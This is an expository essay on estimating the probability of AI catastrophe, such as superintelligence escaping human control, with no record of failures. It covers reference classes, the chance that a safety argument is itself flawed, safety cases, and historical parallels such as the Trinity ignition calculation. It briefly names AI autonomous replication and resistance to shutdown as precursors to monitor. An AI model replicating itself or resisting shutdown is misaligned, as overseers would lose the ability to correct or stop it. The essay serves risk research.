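# Estimating the probability of catastrophe from systems that have never been built

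## What a risk estimate means when there is no record of failures

Researchers and forecasters publish numerical estimates of the chance that future artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Many of the estimates concern superintelligence, a kind of AI system not known to exist that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

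Suppose a company applies for permission to build a superintelligence and estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. The official judging the application can reasonably ask how anyone could know that. An aviation regulator given a similar figure for an engine part could compare it with the service history of similar parts, but superintelligence has no service history.

Part of the difficulty is that "probability" has two meanings. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) separates the frequentist meaning, which is based on how often an event has been observed, from the subjective meaning, which expresses how strongly a person believes the event will occur. A subjective probability is also called a credence. People in the field often call their credence in an AI catastrophe "P(doom)",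 and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it.

Credences can still be good or bad. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of her 10% forecasts come true. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single event cannot establish it. The official is asking for validation, which is evidence, independent of the estimate itself, that the estimate is close to right.

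The official first needs to know what the number refers to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that one figure for the chance of extinction can be useful if readers know exactly which outcome it covers, over what period, what it assumes about how people will deploy AI, and what evidence supports it. Without those details, a precise-looking figure can conceal how much one assessment differs from another. The time horizon matters because a risk of one in a million per year comes to about one in ten thousand over a century. An estimate also depends on what people are assumed to do in the meantime. Beard and colleagues generally read published figures as assuming that people will keep mitigating the risk about as much as they did when the assessor wrote.

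### Three grounds for a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past frequencies, deduction from a model they both trust, or subjective judgment.

To price a policy, a car insurer counts how often similar drivers have had accidents, perhaps starting with those in the same city and then narrowing the group by age or type of car. This set of past cases is called the reference class. Using different data might change the estimate by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate.

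Estimates of asteroid risk also rely on a trusted model. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. From these they derive a relation between an impact's energy and its frequency, which they extend to larger energies. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and destroy global agriculture. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that threshold. This method depends on the system being purely physical, and it fails even for asteroids once human behaviour is involved. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, points out that nobody has a reliable empirical way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid.

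Forecasters have to rely on judgment for one-off political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, observed that a Greek exit could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Judgment can still track evidence. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on Metaculus, the forecasting site that employs her. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on December 15, 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24.

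Estimates of AI catastrophe are like those in the political case, except that no outcome arrives ten weeks later to check them against. In the review by Beard and colleagues, every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a large survey in which AI researchers gave answers from 0% to 100%. Beard and colleagues also explain why evidence has not brought these opinions closer together. A person who reasons by Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the credence held before seeing the evidence, and updates it on the evidence. When there is very little evidence, the answer depends largely on the prior, which would hardly matter if there were plenty.

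Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a subjective probability only lets the forecaster avoid explaining an inductive or deductive basis for it, and that governments should not base policy on it. Hickman replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible", which different readers interpret very differently. Both points hold. Expressing a guess as a number does not give it authority, but the same guess in words has no better foundation and is harder to correct.

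### The reference class problem

Past frequencies would settle much of the dispute if anyone could find comparable cases. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reject them all because none is relevant to whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it.

Freitas-Groff (2023) nevertheless calculated the frequencies in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which is about superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a close relative of superintelligence. The table shows his figures for five of his classes over a fifty-year period.

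| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that go extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Other alleged extinction threats (asteroids, bioweapons) | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
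| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% |

Classifying superintelligence as a new species gives a starting average more than a thousand times higher than classifying it as one more alleged threat. Within the species class, using a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average lowers the figure from 6.69% to 0.524%.

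The row on inventions shows how to calculate a percentage for an event that has never happened. Freitas-Groff gives the chance of extinction a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard starting distribution that puts much of its weight near 0 and 1. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has ended humanity, the average chance after updating is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Ten such inventions give about 4.5%, and eighty give about 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends on the prior and on how many inventions the estimator chooses to count as threatening.

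Even for a well-documented class of catastrophe, the estimated rate depends on how the class is defined. According to *analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of the population, the rate falls to 0.2% a year. All eleven events were epidemics, wars or famines.

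An event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies do not determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that one part of the problem disappears if every probability of an event is conditional on some class. He concedes that the epistemological part remains, and a decision-maker still has to choose a class to reason from.

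Depending on how he combines the classes, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He describes the selection and the weights as judgment calls. He answers the complaint that the exercise ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side choosing its favourite class, by saying that the comparison at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. High estimates rely on what humans did to other animals. That is a fair defence of the exercise as a map of the disagreement, but the exercise does not supply the kind of base rate an insurer uses. An insurer who groups drivers badly can correct the groups after seeing next year's accidents, but nobody can correct a class for superintelligence that way.

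### What can be checked without the catastrophe

An accident-free period is a poor substitute for a record of failures when testing a risk estimate. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014), a study of quantitative risk assessment in engineering, considers a plant with a predicted rate of one accident in a million years. Forty years without an accident is negligible evidence for that prediction, because a plant with a true rate of one in a thousand years would also go forty years without an accident about 96% of the time.

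Without a record of failures, we can still check the estimate's components, its predictions about smaller events, and the track record of the person who made it.

Engineers usually divide a possible accident into steps and compare the estimated rate of each step with experience. Rae and colleagues found a few studies that compared estimates with outcomes, including work by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and on NASA's space shuttle, but these necessarily dealt with frequent events, typically sub-system failures. For AI, even the steps are hard to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that historical data are lacking, realistic test environments are intractable, and dependence between steps is difficult to model. When data are sparse, estimates can differ enormously. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the risk that influenza research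 starts a pandemic, which used the same simple model but produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Checking components also misses any that nobody listed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, while general-purpose AI in open-ended settings does not meet that condition. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts frontier AI with medicine. Regulators who worry that a new drug damages the liver already know what liver damage is and need only find out how often the drug causes it. For frontier AI, the paper argues, analysts cannot list all the events whose probabilities they would estimate.

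Smaller events offer a different test, because a model of catastrophe usually has implications for milder events too. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid with a true chance of 0.004 a year of striking the Earth. A century of records will probably contain no strike (the chance of none is about two in three), but it may contain several close passes, and these near misses improve the estimate. For AI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests tracking precursors such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. If an estimate implies that such behaviour will stay rare and it becomes common, that counts against the estimate, but tracking precursors still doesn't show how likely they are to lead to catastrophe.

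Hickman illustrates how two people might state in advance how an event would change their estimates. The first puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the second at 10%. They put the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1% and 80%, respectively. If the attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies an overall chance of at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times their original estimate. Stating the numbers lets people spot this error before anything happens, although consistent numbers can still be wrong.

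An estimator's record is the most indirect evidence. Beard and colleagues describe a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, but they judge it ill-suited to existential risk because nobody can calibrate an expert on unprecedented events. Hickman thinks success at predicting near-term AI milestones counts for something, since people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably have a poor model of it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if someone who forecasts elections accurately predicted an alien landing, nobody would expect the skill to carry over. The value of a record depends on how similar the questions are. Near-term AI progress is closer to superintelligence than elections are to aliens, but no one has measured how much closer.

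A more modest test, whether a method gives consistent results, doesn't require a record of failures. *Conclusions* (Aven, 2012), the closing chapter of a book on risk assessment, distinguishes reliability, the consistency of the measuring instrument, from validity, its success in measuring what the analyst set out to measure. Rae and colleagues report benchmark exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants from the same data. The teams' estimates for the same accident commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and in some cases by six, so most of the estimates must have been badly wrong. Even if the teams had agreed, their estimates might not have been valid, because they could all have made the same mistake.

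### Acting on an estimate, and what a tiny one requires

It can be reasonable to act on an estimate that has not been validated. Rae and colleagues reject the claim that quantitative risk assessments give accurate totals, but they believe that doing them well probably helps people design safer systems. They also cite a second sense of validity, in which a probability is valid if it adequately describes the assessor's own uncertainty. Such a probability can guide research or precautions. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, for example, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent investigation and precaution. The figure need not be exact, because the conclusion would be much the same at 0.5% or 3%.

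An estimate must be more accurate if it is to be compared with a safety limit. In an example from Rae and colleagues, an aircraft system must have a dangerous fault less than once in a million flight hours, and the analyst estimates 0.8 per million. The estimate supports approval only if its error is below 0.2 per million. If the official's limit for superintelligence were one in a hundred thousand, an estimate of one in a million would have to be right to within a factor of ten. The benchmark teams' estimates for ordinary industrial plants differed from one another by far more than that.

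Without a record of failures, an analyst needs a different kind of evidence to show that a risk is substantial, namely good reasons to give real weight to at least one route to catastrophe. Overlooked routes can only raise the total risk, though overlooked safeguards can lower it. Ignorance is not a good reason to give a route real weight. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, out of modesty, gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a caldera-forming eruption within fifty years. The scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

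Ignorance doesn't justify a very low estimate any more than it justifies a high one. An estimate of one in a million covers every route to catastrophe, so overlooking a single route with a chance of one in ten thousand makes it too low by a factor of a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on why estimates may be too high because, they argue, advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions. The official with the company's application has to worry about estimates that are too low, as would anyone applying a rule that forbids superintelligence until its builders show it to be safe. The company must therefore give reasons to think that its list of routes is nearly complete and that its argument for the upper limit on each route's probability is sound.

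## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Even if the company carefully lists the routes to catastrophe and limits the probability of each, the official still has to allow for a mistake in its reasoning. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much difference that allowance makes. The paper covers physics experiments and other hazards with very low estimated probabilities and very high stakes, and its method needs only elementary probability.

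If scientists report that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, they have estimated the chance assuming their argument is sound, not the overall chance. They can allow for an error in one part of the argument, for instance by reaching the same conclusion in a second way. But as Ord and colleagues point out, no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed.

### The formula

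Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. The scientists' report gives P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound, but the official wants to know P(X), the overall chance of catastrophe.

If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, and it cannot have been both. P(X) is therefore the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is P(A) multiplied by P(X|A), and the same reasoning gives the probability for an unsound argument. So:

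P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they put the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. They think the catastrophe would be highly unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and put its probability in that case at one in a thousand too. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

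P(X) cannot be lower than P(X|¬A) × P(¬A), whatever the report's own estimate. If the scientists refined their work and lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, or even declared the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be about one in a million.

The company in our example estimates the risk from its superintelligence at one in a million. If both unknown probabilities are one in a thousand, the total is about two in a million, well within a limit of one in a hundred thousand. If both are one in a hundred, the total is about one in ten thousand, ten times the limit. The decision therefore depends on two numbers the company's estimate does not include.

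Safety engineers make a similar distinction when they assess a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose sunny forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. The 95% confidence based on that record describes the forecasting process, and it is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability.

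High confidence in a safety argument is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues studied a small fragment of a safety case about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so an assessor would have to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

Even 95% confidence in a safety argument may not be enough to support a low estimate of risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample safety case whose main claim is that a company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. An assessor who was 95% confident in the argument for that claim would still see a 5% chance that the argument fails. If the chance of harm in that case were above 0.2%, that alone would put the total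 risk above 1 in 10,000.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory of gravity, either Newton's or Einstein's. She builds a model from the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, and decides whether to include the other planets. Then she calculates the result. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning they predict the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newton's theory is adequate for many purposes, but not for predicting how electrons behave in atoms.

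If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The probability that the model is adequate is conditional on the theory being sound, because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be adequate. Ord and colleagues treat the correctness of the calculations as independent, since people can calculate correctly from a bad model. Suppose the theory has a 99% chance of being sound, the model has a 95% chance of being adequate if the theory is sound, and the calculations have a 99.9% chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 94% chance of being sound and a 6% chance of failing, mostly because the model may be inadequate.

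Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from its contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. Other errors appear only in extreme conditions. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries that for nine years had a bug affecting only searches of very large lists.

Their example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One member of the boat's crew died.

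Ord and colleagues say that the designers' model neglected the reactions of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, and that these supplied most of the energy. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this common explanation false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at Lawrence Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. The lithium explanation was plausible because physicists' estimate of one key reaction rate rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Whatever the reason, Castle Bravo is still a case of expert physicists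 getting a high-stakes prediction badly wrong.

Ord and colleagues illustrate a failure of theory with Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains his method. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began at a uniform temperature of about 3,900°C and had been losing heat by conduction ever since. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so Kelvin could calculate the Earth's age from the measured rise of about 36°C per kilometre. He estimated 24 million to 400 million years and later settled on about 20 million, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

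Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heat, which was unknown at the time. The *American Scientist* article shows that this is wrong too. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface from only about the outermost 100 kilometres, and including the radioactive heat from that layer would barely have changed Kelvin's answer. His mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior was rigid. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if hot material circulated beneath a solid layer 50 kilometres thick, the measured temperatures could fit an age of up to 2 or 3 billion years. Perry needed no new physics, so Kelvin's error was in his model.

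Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Sun is a better example of theory failure. He calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for at most 100 million years. Nuclear fusion was unknown, and the only other plausible source of energy was the gravitational energy released as the Sun formed. The result agreed with his estimate of the Earth's age and made him more confident in that estimate, although both were far too low.

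Kelvin's range for the Earth's age reflected uncertainty about his measurements, which risk analysts call parameter uncertainty. Even with modern values, his method gives an age of only 24 million to 96 million years.

### How often arguments fail

To use the formula, the official needs to estimate how often arguments that seem sound are flawed. Ord and colleagues start with retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a published paper. They cite a study of a large biomedical database that found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

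Later data give a higher raw rate. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the average for 2000 to 2024 at about 11 per 10,000 papers, but many of these retractions were not for honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues leave fraud aside and cite a study that attributed 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 to unintentional error. Most of the studies in *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* attribute between 64% and 76% to misconduct, and *Retractions in Rheumatology* classifies only 14.9% of that field's retractions as data errors without misconduct. If about a quarter of recent retractions are due to honest error, the rate of retractions for honest error is roughly 3 per 10,000. But an official reading an application from a company that will profit from approval can't ignore misconduct.

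Ord and colleagues use hospitals to estimate how often calculations go wrong, because staff there do simple arithmetic and a mistake can kill. The studies they cite imply that about 1% to 2% of the drug doses given are wrong. They assume that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each simple calculation. One calculation of the risk from a particle collider took about thirty steps, which at that rate gives about a 3% chance of at least one error.

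Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may have fewer errors than hospitals and biomedical journals. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. If the standard uncertainties that scientists report were correct and errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five combined standard uncertainties about 6 times in 10 million. The observed rate was 0.7% for the properties of stable particles, 2.4% for particle physics as a whole, 2% for medicine and 12% for comparisons between laboratories. So physicists also make unexpected errors far more often than their stated uncertainties imply. At one collider, for example, electric current leaking from a nearby railway line disturbed the magnets for years before anyone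 suspected it.

AI research also contains many errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in mathematics and formulas.

This count would be a misleading estimate of P(¬A), because P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) must refer to the same kind of flaw. If "unsound" means containing any mistake, almost every long argument is unsound, but most mistakes are harmless, so P(X|¬A) may be barely higher than P(X|A). If it means containing a mistake serious enough to undermine the conclusion, P(¬A) is lower and P(X|¬A) is higher. Combining the frequency of all mistakes with the danger of the serious ones would exaggerate the risk.

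None of these rates carries over directly to an argument about superintelligence. Experts would examine it more closely than an ordinary paper, which should reduce errors. But the subject is new, the argument would probably be long, and its authors would want a particular answer. Ord and colleagues warn that people tend to reach the answer they want when building a model. The rates make it hard to justify a P(¬A) far below one in a thousand without special evidence, but they don't show how far above that figure it should be.

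### Expert review and a false assumption in 2026

Even if experts have examined the company's argument for years, they may have missed a serious flaw, as a case from 2026 shows. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is authentic, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, although larger versions remain impractical to attack. The Hacker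 News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure could use it in an attack, but nobody had determined whether this was feasible until Mythos found such a symmetry. Confidence in HAWK had rested partly on an unproved assumption about what an attacker could find, and the error was in that assumption rather than in a proof. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the assumption belongs to the model. The search nearly failed, because one of the two AI agents working on the idea had rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work.

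HAWK was only a candidate, and the review was meant to find weaknesses before anyone relied on it. Several candidates in an earlier round of the same standardisation effort also proved insecure, and researchers broke one of them in an hour on a laptop. The failure rate for established schemes may be much lower. But the company's safety argument would also be new, and two years of expert approval would not reduce its chance of failure to one in a thousand.

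AI reviewers may also make surviving arguments more trustworthy. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. All seven that they missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The study did not count false alarms, and a deleted passage differs from a danger that nobody has thought of. Still, the result suggests that reviewers have more trouble noticing what is missing than what is wrong, and Kelvin's model failed because of a missing consideration. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with the teams repeatedly criticizing each other's work. This gives the second team a reason to look for omissions.

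A safety argument can also fail because it gets a simple fact about its setting wrong. Anthropic told its models in cybersecurity tests that they had no internet access, but in September 2026 it reported that a misconfiguration had left some of the tests connected to the open internet. It had searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it believed a model could have had access, but missed a further set of runs that had also been connected. It also revised part of the explanation it had published in July, saying that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. The four incidents it identified all involved tests built by the same outside partner. If Anthropic had estimated the danger of each test separately but assumed that each was isolated, that false assumption would have undermined every estimate.

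### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians can now avoid some calculation errors by writing a proof in a formal language so that a computer program checks every step. The program could have a bug, but the chance of an undetected error in the reasoning becomes very small. P(C) is then close to 1, so P(A) is close to P(T) × P(M|T).

This helps most when the main doubt is about the calculation. In the thirty-step argument, it would remove nearly all of the 3% chance of a calculation error. In the earlier illustration, where the theory was 99% likely to be adequate and the model 95%, it would reduce the chance of failure only from 6.0% to about 5.95%.

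A company that calls a superintelligence "provably safe" can at most mean that certain events will not happen if the system and its surroundings fit a certain description. The real system or its surroundings may not fit that description, and the events that the proof rules out may not include every kind of catastrophe. Checking Kelvin's calculation by machine would have confirmed that his answer followed from his assumptions, but the answer would still have been wrong. Similarly, a proof that a program in an isolated environment cannot reach the internet would offer no protection if someone connected the environment by mistake.

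Engineers can reduce the gap by proving theorems about the code that will run, instead of about a simplified design. They also have to state their assumptions in a formal proof, so the official would know which ones to investigate. But she would need evidence from outside the proof to decide whether the assumptions were true of the hardware, the operators and the people who might try to misuse the system.

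### Objections

An obvious objection to Ord and colleagues is that uncertainty cuts both ways. If an argument may be wrong, the true risk could be lower than the estimate as well as higher. They agree that this is true in general. Rearranging their formula shows when it matters:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Doubt about the argument raises the estimate if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and lowers it if the catastrophe is less likely. When the reported estimate is one in a billion, almost any plausible value of P(X|¬A) is higher. An estimate of 10% can move either way, as the illustrative values in the table show.

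| Reported estimate | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 in a million | 2 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times higher |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 9.9% | Almost none |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% | Nearly halved |
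| 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% | Doubled |

Many estimates of AI catastrophe are closer to 10% than to one in a billion. In his later book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, and wrote that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that when an estimate is high, the real risk cannot be a hundred times higher but could be orders of magnitude lower. So anyone who rejects the company's estimate of one in a million because the argument behind it could be wrong should apply the same test to a campaigner's estimate of 10%, which may well fall as a result.

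Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because there is always some chance that the argument for its safety is flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that people can sometimes know very small probabilities, such as the odds of winning a lottery. However, the mechanism of a lottery is well understood, and that of superintelligence is not. The risks also don't cancel out for superintelligence if there are specific reasons to think that building it could be dangerous. The company could argue that superintelligence would prevent other catastrophes, but it would have to support that claim with evidence.

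The method also applies to the paper that proposes it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. They suppose a 90% chance that their own argument is badly flawed and that people should take reported estimates at face value. In their example, the estimate is then 90% of one in a billion plus 10% of one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. The paper does contain errors: its explanations of Castle Bravo and of Kelvin's mistake are wrong, and the 2008 version calls the Mars Climate Orbiter the "Observer". These errors don't affect the formula, which follows from the rules of probability, but they illustrate how easily mistakes survive in a careful paper.

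The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X|¬A). Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest term to estimate, and their value of one in a thousand was only an example. They suggest working backwards from the acceptable risk to find how low P(X|¬A) must be. If the official's limit is one in a hundred thousand, P(X|¬A) must be below one in a thousand when the company's argument has a 1% chance of failing, and below one in five thousand when that chance is 5%.

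Such a low figure would be hard to support. If the argument fails, the official has only whatever other reasons she has for thinking that superintelligence is safe. Those reasons are disputed even among AI researchers, whereas the reasons for thinking that dropping a pencil is safe are overwhelming. The company could offer a second argument, but it would reduce the risk much less if it relied on the same assumptions as the first.

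## How the atomic bomb and particle colliders were judged safe

Physicists faced a problem like the official's before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and again before two particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008. They had to judge whether a device that nobody had ever run could destroy the world. They went ahead each time, and their reasons are on record.

### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released by fusion could heat the neighbouring air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, the group's authority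 on fusion, recalls working through the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

The best-known version of the calculation is in a report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, the year after the test. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, a reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot region loses it, so the three physicists compared the two rates at a range of temperatures. The energy came from pairs of nitrogen nuclei fusing, which releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) per reaction. It was lost mostly as radiation, because hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit X-rays, and air is transparent to those X-rays. The reaction dies out if the ratio of losses to gains, which the report called the "safety factor", is above 1.

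Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made pessimistic assumptions, for example that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The Los Alamos calculations gave a safety factor of about 60 at 3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees, more than a hundred times the temperature the physicists expected from a fission bomb. The factor fell below 3 near 10 MeV, a temperature that only bombs far larger than those then planned could approach.

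A safety factor, unlike a probability, shows how wrong the inputs would have to be before the conclusion failed, and other people can measure those inputs. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. This is the kind of validation the official wants, although it came years after the test.

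The argument had gaps in 1945. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that even the 1946 report allowed for a more complicated form of burning that it had not analysed, and called for further work because the experimental basis was unsatisfactory. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes Ord's *The Precipice* as saying that Enrico Fermi, who also worked on the problem, worried about undiscovered phenomena at such extreme temperatures. The report also left out one reaction, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. That reaction could not set the air on fire, but its omission shows that leading nuclear physicists could overlook a global effect of the bomb.

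### Compton's three in a million

According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, Compton said he would not have proceeded with the 1945 test if calculation had shown more than about a three in a million chance of vaporising the Earth. Buck wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower but did not state it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Popular accounts often present Compton's limit as the estimated chance of destroying the world.

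Some evidence supports Buck's account. She also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, and CounterPunch quotes nearly the same sentence from Compton's 1956 memoir. Kent adds that Compton apparently never corrected her, although the article made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives. Kent concludes that Compton probably did say what Buck reported.

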